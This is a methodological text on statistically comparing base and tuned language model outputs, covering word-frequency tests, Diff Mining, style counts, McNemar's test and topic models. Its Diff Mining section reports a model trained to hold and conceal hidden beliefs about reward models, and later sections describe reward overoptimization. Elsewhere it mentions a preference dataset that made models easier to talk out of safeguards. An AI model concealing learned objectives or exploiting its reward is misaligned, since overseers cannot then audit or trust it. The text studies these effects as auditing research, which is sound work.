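Kilgarriff (2001), in *Comparing Corpora*, measured how far real text departs from the assumption that words occur independently. He randomly split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus of British English into two halves, so any difference between the halves was accidental. For each word he computed a term of the chi-square statistic that would average 0.5 if words were independent. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 even for the rarest group. Because chi-square grows with the square of the z-score, z-scores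 would be about six times too large for the most common words and one and a half times too large for the rarest. The error is probably smaller for model outputs, because each of Kilgarriff's texts had at least 20,000 words, which leaves much more room for repetition than a chatbot's answer does.

If a word's uses always come in groups of *m*, the number of independent events is the count divided by *m*. The variance is then roughly *m* times as large, so the z-score falls by a factor of √*m*. If the uses of "radar" came in fives, its z-score would fall from 3.2 to 1.4.

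Resampling by prompt measures the effect directly. The researcher draws prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Both models' responses to a prompt stay together, and a prompt drawn twice counts twice. The researcher then recomputes δ, repeats the procedure about a thousand times, and uses the standard deviation of the results in place of the formula's standard error. Each prompt has a 37% chance of being left out of a given round. If all of Instruct's uses of "theanine" came from a single abstract, they would disappear from more than a third of the rounds and the word's δ would vary enormously, while the δ for "firstly" would hardly change.

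A simpler safeguard is to report each word's *document frequency*, the number of responses that contain it at least once. If a word appeared 91 times across 85 responses, that would suggest the model uses it habitually, whereas 19 uses in only two responses would suggest that the word comes from the topic of those responses. The log-odds ratio can also be calculated from document frequencies, counting responses instead of words, so that a word repeated many times in one response counts only once.

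Kilgarriff's own remedy is the Mann–Whitney test, which divides each set of texts into equal-sized samples, ranks all the samples by how often a word appears in them, and checks whether one set tends to have higher ranks. A sample with 88 uses takes the top rank, no matter how far ahead of the next it is. Kilgarriff applied the test to recorded conversations by men and women and compared the results with published chi-square lists for the same corpus. Of the 25 most common words in the conversations, twelve appeared in the chi-square lists, but only "a" appeared in his. For model outputs, the samples could be batches of a few hundred responses. If the batches are too small, they contain no uses of most words, and the test has nothing to rank.

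### Testing thousands of words at once

If two models wrote identically and words were independent, 5% of words would have z-scores above 1.96 or below -1.96. In a vocabulary of 20,000 words, that is 1,000 false discoveries. Juzek and Ward report 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base and describe no correction for the number of tests, so some of the 814 are probably there by chance.

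Controlling the *false discovery rate* limits the expected share of mistakes on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all *m* words from smallest to largest and finds the last position *k* at which the p-value is no larger than *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the share of mistakes the researcher will accept. Every word up to that position stays on the list. With 20,000 words, *q* = 5% and 800 words on the list, the cut-off is a p-value of 0.002, or a z-score of about 3.1. "Theanine" would miss it and "radar" would narrowly pass. The procedure cannot correct p-values that clumping has made too small, so the researcher has to deal with clumping first.

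Juzek and Ward compared Instruct's continuations with the real second halves of the abstracts and found that Instruct also used 813 of the 814 words more often than the human authors did. This is weaker support than it seems, because both comparisons use the same Instruct text. If Instruct happened to write at length about theanine, the word would look overused compared with both Base and the human authors. A better test is to find the words with half of the prompts and recompute their z-scores on the other half, so that the words are checked on new data.

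Earlier research also supports the method independently. Juzek and Ward collected 32 words that other studies had described as typical of language models, and 28 of them were on their own list. The method therefore finds real habits, and its errors are mostly other words that it picks up along with them.

### Topic words and cleaned text

Juzek and Ward checked the texts and found that several abstracts in the sample were about radar, and that Instruct kept using the word "radar" in its continuations while Base did not. They regard this as an artefact that a larger sample would reduce. It might also reflect a real change, in which case better statistics would not fully solve the problem. If Instruct stays on the subject of the prompt and Base drifts away from it, Instruct will use more of every prompt's topic words, and the list will fill with unrelated nouns. A researcher could test this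 by measuring how many of the prompt's distinctive words each model repeats.

Even with the same prompts, the models' answers can differ in content. Resampling by prompt helps distinguish topic words that depend on a few prompts from those that the tuned model brings into hundreds of different answers. The log-odds ratios of the first group become uncertain, while the second group correctly stays on the list.

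How researchers prepare the text also affects what they can find. Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o remove repetitive loops and comments such as "Certainly, here is ..." from the continuations. This suited their interest in scientific English, but such openings are among the clearest marks of tuning, as the classifiers of Sun and colleagues showed. GPT-4o also returned the whole cleaned text, so it could have changed other words or added words it tends to overuse. A researcher can avoid this by using the language model only to find where the comment begins and removing the comment with code. Counting words before and after cleaning would show how much difference it made.

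### Stock phrases

The same formulas apply to pairs, triples and longer runs of adjacent words, called *n-grams*, where *n* is the number of words. Applying them to n-grams can show that a model keeps writing "it is important to note", which a list of single words would miss.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, applied Monroe and colleagues' z-score to pairs of words. They simulated a social network in which five language models wrote 145,090 posts and comments in the voices of assigned characters. They compared how often each model used every word pair with how often the other four models used it, with a prior based on the whole collection.

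The lists are easy to recognize as writing styles. GLM-4's included "beautifully captures", "resonates deeply" and "aligns perfectly", and Gemma's included "stop trying" and "fancy way". Magistral opened with "alright listen", and Qwen favoured "let's build". Single words would have been much less informative, since "deeply" or "way" could appear in almost any style.

The list for OpenAI's gpt-oss was different and included "merkle root", "zk snark" and "audit trail", the first two of which are cryptography terms. Roytburg and Ippolito say that these phrases reflect topic as well as style. They rotated the characters among the models, so one character's interest in cryptography would not explain the pattern by itself. The model seems to have steered conversations towards the subject. But agents in a network reply to one another, so a subject that one agent raises can spread, which makes their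 posts even less independent than answers to separate prompts.

Longer phrases are rarer, and there are far more of them, so the prior and the correction for multiple tests matter more for phrase lists than for word lists. One overused phrase can also produce several entries on the list. Gemma's list had both "just fancy" and "fancy way", which probably come from the single phrase "just a fancy way". Logistic regression would split the credit between the two, but log-odds ratios give full credit to both, so the researcher has to merge them by hand or keep only the longest version.

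Roytburg and Ippolito evidently deleted common words before forming the pairs, since "just a fancy" became "just fancy" and "strikes a chord" became "strikes chord". This saves space, but it would also remove many stock phrases that consist almost entirely of common words. N-grams also miss patterns with a variable part, such as "It's not about X, it's about Y", because the words that fill the gaps keep changing.

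Monroe and colleagues also recomputed their z-scores over a moving window of dates, to see when "Iraq" became a Republican word and when it became a Democratic one. A researcher could use checkpoints in place of dates to follow a phrase through a tuning run and see whether its use levels off or keeps growing after answer quality peaks.

### Comparing probabilities instead of counts

Much of the difficulty so far comes from sampling. The base model used "nuanced" only once, which is weak evidence of how likely it was to use the word. Someone who can run both models can look at their probabilities directly, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing so.

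Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a *logit*, then converts these logits into probabilities. Diff Mining feeds the base and tuned models the same existing text, usually random web pages, and subtracts the base model's logit for each token from the tuned model's. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities plus a constant shared by every token at that point in the text, so ranking tokens by the difference is the same as ranking them by the log ratio. The log ratio is closely related to the log-odds ratio, but it needs no smoothing because no token has a probability of exactly zero.

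By default, the method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each of these 30,000 positions it picks the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they were picked. Kocher and colleagues found that averaging the differences gave noisy results or none. Counting appearances works better, much as ranks and document frequencies do, because a huge change at a few positions cannot dominate the list.

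One test model had learned false facts about baking cakes. On ordinary web text, its logit for "cake" was higher than the base model's at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. An increase of that size makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. But if the probability of "cake" rose from one in ten million to nineteen in ten million, the word would still almost never appear in a sample, so counting words in the outputs would not reveal the change.

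The method finds habits of style as well as subjects. For a Llama model tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright". For another model that had learned to hint at the word "smile" without saying it, the list included "selfies" and "photos", but about half of the top twenty tokens were short words attached to a dash, such as "—you" and "—it". These are unrelated to smiling and look like a side effect of the tuning.

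A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Kocher and colleagues report that the top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. The top tokens also depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced colour words, matching a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", matching a belief about how to write probabilities.

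The figure of a third is generous, because Kocher and colleagues could see the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. They counted "Tech" as a match for the belief that reward models give higher scores to answers urging users to keep up with technology, which few people would guess from the token. "Kotlin" suggests that something about Kotlin code has changed, but not that the model avoids a particular feature of the language. An investigator would still have to question the model about each subject. The list of tokens also included digits and words like "for" and "in".

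A variant of the method can partly separate the different things a model has learned. It uses non-negative matrix factorization to look for groups of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model tuned on documents about cake baking and comments in computer code, it produced a group of baking words and a group of programming words. A third group consisted mainly of fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings.

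Diff Mining requires the logits of both models, and it currently works only if both divide text into the same tokens. Companies that offer a model only through an online service may reveal the probabilities of just the top few tokens at each position, or none, so outsiders usually have to count words in outputs instead. Diff Mining also scores one token at a time, so it cannot directly find stock phrases. Because it measures the models on web pages rather than on their own outputs, a token can rank high without being common in the tuned model's answers. Log-odds ratios on sampled responses are needed to tell whether users would see the change.

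## Counting openers, lists, emoji and other features of style

A word list leaves out much of what a reader notices first in a chatbot's answer, such as a cheerful opening, a column of bullet points or a row of emoji. Most programs that count words discard punctuation and line breaks, so they lose the layout. A *style count* can capture these features. It is the number or share of responses with a surface feature that code can check. Layout is worth counting because Sun and colleagues' classifier could identify most chat models' responses from formatting marks alone. A style count captures much less than a classifier does, but a result such as a rise in the share of answers with bullet lists from 20% to 45% needs no further interpretation.

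### Rules for five features

The rules below ignore capitalization. Except for length, they apply to a response after a program has deleted any blocks of computer code.

| Feature | Rule | Text that the rule miscounts |
|---|---|---|
| Stock opener | The response starts with "certainly", "sure", "of course", "absolutely" or "great question", followed by a punctuation mark | "Certainly, Tuesday works for me", in an email that the user asked the model to draft |
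| Bullet list | At least two lines in a row start with a hyphen, an asterisk or a bullet sign, then a space | A conversation in a story, with a hyphen before each speaker's line |
| Bold text or header | Two asterisks, some text and two more asterisks on one line, with no space just inside either pair; or a line that starts with one to six number signs and a space | `2**3 + 4**2`, a sum in the notation of the Python language |
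| Emoji | The response contains a character on the Unicode standard's emoji list, other than a digit, number sign or asterisk | A product name followed by ™, which is on the list |
| Length | The number of strings separated by spaces or line breaks | A Chinese paragraph, which has no spaces and so counts as one word |

Small changes to a rule can change the count. A response that begins "'Certainly' is more formal than 'sure'" only quotes an opener. The rule correctly skips this response because it starts with a quotation mark, but a program that strips punctuation first would count it. A fixed list of phrases also goes out of date. If tuning replaces "Certainly!" with "You've got it!", the count falls even though the model still opens with the same kind of phrase. A researcher can avoid this by tabulating the first three words of every response, then building the list from the responses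 to half of the prompts and counting matches in the rest.

Counting a bullet list only where two or more consecutive lines start with a hyphen and a space excludes negative numbers such as "-5" and single-line signatures such as "- Anna". This rule misses lists with blank lines between items unless the program skips blank lines, and numbered lists need a separate rule.

Emoji are harder to count than to detect, because one emoji can consist of several characters. A flag is a pair of special letters, and a family of three is a man, a woman and a child joined by two invisible characters. A program that counts characters would record the family as five emoji, or three if it ignores the joiners, so programs should count the symbols that a reader sees. Unicode's emoji list is also arbitrary at the edges, since it includes the heavy check mark but not the ordinary one. *ReFormBench* (2026), a test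 of whether language models can correct the format of their answers, avoids this problem by using a broader category of "visual symbols" that covers emoji, icons, check marks and stars.

Length has no standard unit. Zhang and colleagues counted words, while *Creative Priming* (2026), a study of training models to give less predictable answers, counted tokens. Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so the study used one model's tokenizer for every response. It also measured average sentence length in words, because a long response can consist of short fragments.

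Before relying on a rule, a researcher should read perhaps a hundred responses that it marked and a hundred that it did not, for each model separately. An error that affects both models equally mostly cancels out in the comparison. But if the tuned model writes more Python code without marking it as code, a rule that detects headers will mistake more Python comments for headers, because both start with a number sign. Tuning would then seem to have increased the use of headers when it had not.

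### Share, count or rate

The same feature can give three different numbers: the share of responses that contain it, the average count per response, and the rate per 1,000 words.

The share of responses with a given feature is a good measure for features that occur at most once per response, such as openers, and a single odd response can hardly affect it. However, it counts a response with one emoji the same as a response with twenty, and it cannot rise much if it starts high.

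A count per response measures how much of a feature each response contains, but it usually grows with length, and a few extreme responses can dominate it. A rate per 1,000 words adjusts for length but is just as vulnerable to extremes. Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found that one model used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single text repeated it 308 times. Rates are also wrong for openers. If two models both open 30% of their answers with "Certainly!" but one writes answers twice as long, that model's rate per 1,000 words will be half the other's.

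### McNemar's test for paired responses

In an invented example, a researcher gives the same 1,000 prompts to a base model and a tuned model, and finds a stock opener in 20 of the base model's responses and 310 of the tuned model's. Each prompt produces a pair of responses, so it belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether the opener appears in both responses, only the base model's, only the tuned model's, or neither.

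| | Tuned model uses the opener | Tuned model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model uses the opener | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Base model does not | 295 | 685 | 980 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

On 700 prompts, the models either both use the opener or both leave it out. These prompts give no evidence about which model uses it more. McNemar's test therefore considers only the 300 prompts on which the models differ. If tuning had no effect on the opener, each of these prompts would be equally likely to fall in either cell, like the toss of a coin. With *b* prompts on which only the tuned model uses the opener and *c* on which only the base model does, the test statistic is

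χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (295 − 5)²/300 ≈ 280.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance cannot plausibly explain this difference. The approximation behind this threshold is poor when the models differ on about two dozen prompts or fewer, and the researcher should then calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

The change is 29 percentage points, a size the statistic does not measure. The standard error of the change is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. Here that is about 1.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 26 to 32 points.

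Any test would have detected a difference this large, but pairing matters more for small changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lists appear in 400 base responses and 430 tuned ones. If 370 prompts produce a list from both models, then *b* is 60 and *c* is 30, so χ² is 10 and the p-value is 0.002. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of 0.17. Because *b* and *c* can't be calculated from the totals alone, others can't run the paired test if a researcher publishes only the totals.

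The test works for any yes-or-no outcome on the same items. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, used it to compare two methods of identifying the human-written continuation of a text. On 600 texts where the alternative came from a Llama model, one method was right 84.7% of the time and the other 80.5%, but the difference was not significant. For a gap of 25 texts not to be significant, the methods must have disagreed on at least roughly 150.

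McNemar's test assumes one response per model for each prompt. If there are several, the researcher can compute the share of each model's responses that have the feature for every prompt, then resample the prompts, as for word ratios. A researcher who tests fifty features also needs to correct for multiple tests.

### Longer answers contain more of everything

Tuning with a reward often makes answers longer. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found in three settings that most of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gains from the usual reward models. Comparing a tuned model with its base model therefore often means comparing long answers with short ones.

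Longer answers alone can look like a change in style. If both models put a bullet list in one paragraph out of ten, at random, a four-paragraph answer has a 34% chance of containing a list and an eight-paragraph answer has a 57% chance. The share of responses with lists rises by 23 percentage points and the average number of bullets per response doubles, although both models use lists at the same rate per paragraph.

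The rate per 1,000 words would correctly show no change in this example. Cutting all responses to the same length is another simple adjustment, but it removes features that tend to come late, such as closing offers of help. A researcher can also compare only pairs of responses that are about equally long, although the prompts that produce such pairs may not be typical.

Logistic regression uses all of the responses. It models the probability *p* that a response contains a list as

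log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*T + *c* log *L*,

where T is 1 for the tuned model and 0 for the base model, and *L* is the length in words. If the lists come only from length, *b* will be close to zero. If *b* is 0.7, the odds of a list are about twice as high for the tuned model as for the base model at the same length.

Researchers should report both the raw figure and the one adjusted for length, because users see the full answers. Adjusting for length can also hide part of the change that the researcher wants to measure, if the model writes longer answers because it has learned to list every option.

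*Creative Priming* reports style counts for several training methods, and two of them show how far response length can explain changes in style. DGRPO cut the average response from 261 tokens to 23 and the share of responses with bold text from 81% to 0.5%. A 23-token response has little room for formatting, so the drop in bold text may simply result from the shorter length. Under DARLING, responses grew by 57% and list use doubled. If lists appeared at a constant rate per token, the extra length could raise the share of responses with lists by at most about 57%, so length probably does not explain the whole increase. The study used these counts to check an embedding-based measure, which rises whether a model changes what it writes about or only how it writes.

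### Lists in overoptimized outputs

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that simple counts can describe the results of overoptimization. They studied ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models in the hope that the models make different mistakes. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same preference data with different random seeds. The researchers tuned policies against single reward models and against ensembles, and tracked a few statistics during tuning.

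For a chat assistant tuned to be helpful, researchers measured the share of answers that matched a pattern for lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses matched. After tuning, the share was roughly 50% for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. Longer answers are unlikely to explain the increase, because at a constant chance of a match per word, answers would have to be about eight times as long, and the researchers capped outputs at 256 tokens.

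With an ensemble as the reward, policies that summarized Reddit posts wrote summaries twice as long as before. The longest sequence of characters shared with the post, a measure of copying, also doubled. In the preference data, people had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. For news summaries, where the reward was for consistency with the article, outputs instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer figures to get wrong.

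Ensembles improved quality overall but did not prevent these changes, because all the reward models gave higher scores to the same features. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Averaging removes the reward models' independent errors but leaves the errors they share.

Eisenstein and colleagues' counts show that the policies moved far beyond anything in the preference data. They do not show that the lists made the answers worse, because the study did not compare the same answers with and without a list. Because the shares in the preference data were equal, a researcher who had counted lists there before tuning would have had no reason to expect more of them.

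Zhang and colleagues later found something similar. They counted seven features: length, bold text, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. They trained one of their reward models on data without bold text or lists, and it had almost no preference for lists and a slight preference for bold text. Yet the policy tuned with it still used more of both than before. List items often start with a bold label, so the two features may have increased together. Counting how often both occur in the same response would help to check this, since separate counts cannot show it.

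### Counting grammar

Style counts can also cover grammar. In 1988, the linguist Douglas Biber compiled a widely used set of features to study how speech differs from writing. It includes *nominalizations*, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", and *present participial clauses*, such as the first half of "Stuffing his mouth with cookies, Joe ran out the door". A parser works out each sentence's structure, and another program uses Biber's definitions to calculate each feature's rate. The parser makes mistakes, especially on fragments and lists, so these counts need checking by hand as much as bullet counts do.

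Reinhart and colleagues used 66 of these features to compare people with six language models. They took human texts from six genres, including academic articles, fiction and podcast transcripts, gave each model roughly the first 500 words to continue, and compared the continuations with what the human author had written next. After they removed failed responses, 8,290 texts remained. The models included two sizes of Llama 3, each in a version that was only pretrained and one that was also instruction-tuned. The table gives some of the models' rates as percentages of the human rate.

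| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 words | Llama 8B, pretrained | Llama 8B, tuned | Llama 70B, pretrained | Llama 70B, tuned | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 94% | 224% | 102% | 261% | 527% |
| Nominalizations | 14.6 | 88% | 145% | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Pairs of words joined by "and" or similar | 6.1 | 92% | 187% | 97% | 170% | 194% |
| "Because" | 1.5 | 121% | 38% | 105% | 38% | 20% |
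| Contractions | 18.1 | 142% | 141% | 129% | 139% | 60% |
| Passives that do not name who acted | 7.8 | 101% | 96% | 98% | 89% | 53% |

The pretrained models used most of these features about as often as people did. Tuning made participial clauses about two and a half times as common and cut the use of "because" by roughly two thirds. The changes were similar at both model sizes. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning pushes models towards a dense style with many nouns.

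Contractions show why the base model is a better reference than human writing for studying tuning. The base and tuned versions of Llama both used them much more than people did, but tuning barely changed the rate. GPT-4o has no public pretrained version, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its avoidance of passives came from tuning.

The comparison is flawed because the two kinds of model received different prompts. The pretrained models only continued the text, while the tuned ones were also told to match its style and write exactly 500 words. This instruction should have brought the tuned models closer to the human texts, so it probably does not explain why they were further away, but it could have affected individual features. Llama's instruction tuning also combined several kinds of training, so the results do not isolate the effect of a reward.

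Counting features one at a time can also make two sets of texts look more alike than they are. A linear classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature, distinguished the pretrained models' texts from human texts with only about 76% accuracy, compared with about 92% for the tuned models' texts. A random forest, which can also use combinations of features, reached at least 93% for both. The pretrained models used each feature at a rate fairly close to that of people but combined the features in unusual ways.

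### Differences between genres and between generations

A *register* is a variety of language suited to a situation, such as casual conversation or a research article. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) applied Biber's features to seven instruction-tuned models in five registers. They cut every text to between 400 and 440 tokens, so length could not affect the comparison. Their prompts described the situation and left the choice of a suitable style to the model, rather than supplying a text to continue.

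In every register, the models used participial clauses and nominalizations more often than humans did, except for the Qwen models in stories. Other differences depended on the register. The models used more ordinary nouns than humans did in conversation but fewer in academic writing, so an average over both could show no difference. A researcher who compares outputs before and after tuning should therefore also report counts for each type of prompt. Nieth and colleagues tested no pretrained models, so their results do not show which of these differences came from tuning.

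They also measured how much two samples of human texts differ from each other, and every model's texts differed from human texts by more than that. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses a similar baseline, the typical difference between two consecutive passages of human text. In a study of tuning, the equivalent is the difference between two samples from the base model.

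*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos et al., 2026) compares older, purely pretrained models with newer, instruction-tuned ones on the opening paragraphs of news stories. Average sentence length rose from 18–20 tokens in the older models to 26–30 in the newer ones, while journalists averaged 22. The averages alone don't show how rare short sentences became. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer fell from 35–39% of the older models' sentences to 1–4% of the newer models', compared with about a third for journalists.

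Tuning is only one possible cause, since the newer models also had different training data and a different prompt. That prompt suggested a paragraph of two or three sentences, which could lead a model to put more into each sentence.

Many readers regard the em dash as a sign of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that tuning on human ratings would make em dashes more common if raters associate them with precise, articulate prose. Yet Gude and colleagues found very few in GPT-4o's news paragraphs. Their result covers only one model and one genre, so it does not refute the suggestion, but it shows that a count from one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

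### Features that nobody counted, and features that fit

Style counts measure only the features a researcher chose to count. Eisenstein and colleagues first identified the changes in their policies by hand and then chose statistics to measure them. A researcher who starts with a fixed list of features can miss a change that any reader would notice. Having a language model propose features makes the list longer but does not guarantee that it is complete.

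Counting simple features of the text misses some important changes. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activations into many features, to find what separates preferred from rejected responses in Dolci, a public preference dataset. They found that training on Dolci made a model easier to talk out of its safeguards, which counts of bold text and emoji would not have revealed.

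Counting a feature also does not show whether it suits the answer. *ReFormBench* includes cases that require a given format and cases that forbid it. For example, 52 require a layout that aligns a text with its translation, and 9 forbid it. The layout adds the same amount to a style count whether it is correct or a mistake.

A text can shift towards typical AI style without readers liking it less. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from research papers. The new versions had longer words and a less varied vocabulary. In a pilot study, 20 experts rated the improved passages as clearer and more exciting overall, though they also expressed negative attitudes towards the use of language models.

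Sorting prompts by type can partly show whether lists suit the answers they appear in. If lists become more common only in recipes and installation guides, the change may help readers, but lists in letters of condolence would be a clear fault. Code can also check whether a model uses a list after a user has asked for plain prose. For most ordinary questions, though, someone has to read the answer to decide whether a list belongs there.

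## Topic models and what they show when the prompts are the same

A style count requires the researcher to choose features in advance. A *topic model* instead finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, such as "oven", "butter" and "flour", and estimates how much of each text comes from each group. If tuning changed what a model writes about, the topics' shares should change. But when the original and tuned models answer the same prompts, the prompts determine most of the subject matter, so the shares barely differ between the models.

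### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. A topic in LDA is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. A cooking topic might give "oven" a probability of 2% and "mortgage" almost none. The researcher fixes the number of topics, *K*, and LDA treats each text as the product of a simple random process:

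1. Draw the text's topic shares θ₁, …, θ_K, which add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. For each word position, draw a topic, with probability θₖ for topic *k*.
3. Draw the word from that topic's distribution.

The probability of word *w* at any position is therefore θ₁β₁(*w*) + … + θ_Kβ_K(*w*), where βₖ(*w*) is the word's probability in topic *k*. Suppose a text is 70% cooking and 30% money, and "cost" has a probability of 0.1% in the cooking topic and 2% in the money topic. The probability of "cost" at any position in that text is then 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.67%.

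People don't write this way, and the process ignores word order. It is useful because an algorithm can work backwards from the words to the topics and shares that would make those words most probable. "Oven" and "butter" end up in the same topic because they often appear in the same texts. The algorithm produces *K* word distributions and a set of shares for each text. The researcher has to name the topics, and Blei and colleagues claim only that the topics are a useful way to represent word probabilities.

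Unlike clustering, which puts each text in one group, LDA lets a text mix several topics. BERTopic, despite its name, is a clustering method that works on embeddings.

### The structural topic model

LDA ignores who wrote each text. The *structural topic model* lets topic shares depend on known facts about a text, called covariates. *stm* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2019) describes software for fitting it. To study tuning, a researcher would fit one topic model to all the responses, with a covariate T that is 1 for responses from the tuned model and 0 for those from the base model. LDA's first step is replaced by one that draws a score for each topic *k* in a response from a normal distribution with mean *a*ₖ + *b*ₖT, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.

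The researcher can then test for a shift by regressing each topic's share on T. Because the shares are estimates, the software repeats the regression with many plausible sets of shares and widens the confidence intervals to reflect this uncertainty. In political blog posts from 2008, Roberts and colleagues found that a topic about the Bush administration made up a larger share of liberal posts than of conservative ones.

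The regression treats texts as independent, but two models' outputs for the same prompt are related. A researcher can instead subtract the base model's topic share from the tuned model's for each prompt, then resample the prompts to estimate uncertainty.

A covariate can also change the word probabilities within a topic. The logarithm of a word's probability is then, up to a constant, a baseline plus separate adjustments for the topic, the source and the combination of the two. In the blog posts, liberals writing about Guantánamo favoured "torture", while conservatives favoured legal terms such as "law". For a tuned model, the source adjustment would identify words the model overuses whatever the topic, much like a log-odds ratio that accounts for subject matter. When the prompts are identical, these adjustments are likely to reveal more than the topic shares do.

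### An example with ten prompts

In an invented example, a base model and a tuned model answer the same ten prompts, four about cooking, three about travel and three about money. Each answer has 100 words, half of which are *stop words*, very common words such as "the". This proportion is realistic, since about 500 stop words made up 40–50% of the text in the newspaper articles and presidential addresses analysed in *Pulling Out the Stops* (Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno, 2017).

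Tuning has changed the model's answers in two ways. Every answer now replaces 15 impersonal stop words with words that address the reader, such as "you" and "your". Travel answers also use 5 of their 50 subject words for prices. The table gives the average topic shares that an ideal topic model would find.

| Most probable words in the topic | Base, with stop words | Tuned, with stop words | Base, without | Tuned, without |
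|---|---|---|---|---|
| oven, butter, flour | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| train, hotel, museum | 15% | 13.5% | 30% | 27% |
| savings, loan, price | 15% | 16.5% | 30% | 33% |
| the, of, which | 40% | 25% | – | – |
| you, your, if | 10% | 25% | – | – |

When stop words are included, the largest change in the table is in how the model addresses the reader. Removing them eliminates that change and leaves a three-point shift from travel to money. This shift understates the change in content, because money rose from nothing to 10% of the subject words in travel answers, but the average also includes seven prompts where the content stayed the same. Comparing shares separately for each type of prompt would avoid this problem.

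The rest of the table reflects only the prompts. Cooking has a 40% share because 40% of the prompts are about cooking.

Some changes would not show up in either version. If the tuned model wrote twice as much about everything, each topic's share would stay the same because the shares always add up to 100%. Roberts and colleagues list dropping punctuation among the most common preparation steps, along with removing stop words and reducing words to their stems. Dropping punctuation removes exclamation marks, bullets and the asterisks around bold text before the fitting starts. Some stop lists also include "certainly" and "sure", which are typical openers.

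Real topic models also sort words less neatly. "The" is so frequent that it tends to rank high in many topics, although a suitable prior can confine most stop words to a few. Researchers delete stop words partly for this reason, but they can do so after fitting the model instead of before. Schofield and colleagues fitted 50 topics to *New York Times* articles and measured coherence, a score for how well a topic's top words belong together. Coherence averaged 0.127 when they removed stop words before fitting, 0.121 when they removed them afterwards, and 0.060 when they left them in. A researcher can therefore fit one model with stop words, check whether their use changed, and then hide them to read the subjects. One drawback is that some common subject words seemed to drop out of the topics.

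### Fifteen models and the same ninety questions

McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a structural topic model to compare 15 language models that had answered the same 90 questions. The language models were versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the questions came from four statistics exams, from high school to doctoral level. Each answer included an explanation, which gave 1,350 texts. McGee and colleagues fitted one topic model to all the texts because 90 per language model were too few for separate fits, and because topic shares can be compared only if the topics are the same. The covariates were the language model, the exam, the question type (multiple choice or short answer) and whether the question had an image. They tried 12 to 22 topics, chose 20, and named each topic by reading its typical words and explanations.

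Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 55% to 78%, but nearly all the models had the same broad pattern of topic shares. McGee and colleagues conclude that the models organize statistical reasoning in the same way but differ in how reliably they apply it. A simpler explanation for the shared pattern is that the models answered the same questions, since any model that explains a histogram has to write about histograms.

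McGee and colleagues also counted the questions on which each topic had an average share of at least 25%. The counts total 108 across 90 questions, so a typical question has about one main topic, whichever model answers it. Eighteen of the 20 topics covered more than one question, which McGee and colleagues take as evidence that the topics capture general patterns of reasoning. But exams have multiple questions on the same subject, so topics that tracked only subject matter would also cover several questions each.

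The topic shares also failed to reflect one clear difference in the models' behaviour. Counting the outcomes showed that GPT-5 reached no conclusion on 19% of the multiple-choice questions, while Grok 4.3 always gave an answer. When McGee and colleagues added the outcome of each response as a covariate, they found no evidence that topic shares depended on it.

Models from the same company worded their explanations slightly more alike than models from different companies did. McGee and colleagues removed stop words and compared explanations of the same question by the cosine similarity of their TF-IDF vectors, which is 0 for texts with no words in common and 1 for texts with identical vectors. The similarity averaged 0.510 for two models from the same company and 0.481 for two from different companies, a difference of 0.029 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.037).

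None of these comparisons was between a model and its own tuned version. A purely pretrained base model might produce text unrelated to the prompt's subject, and its topic shares would then differ more from the tuned model's.

### When the prompt leaves the subject open

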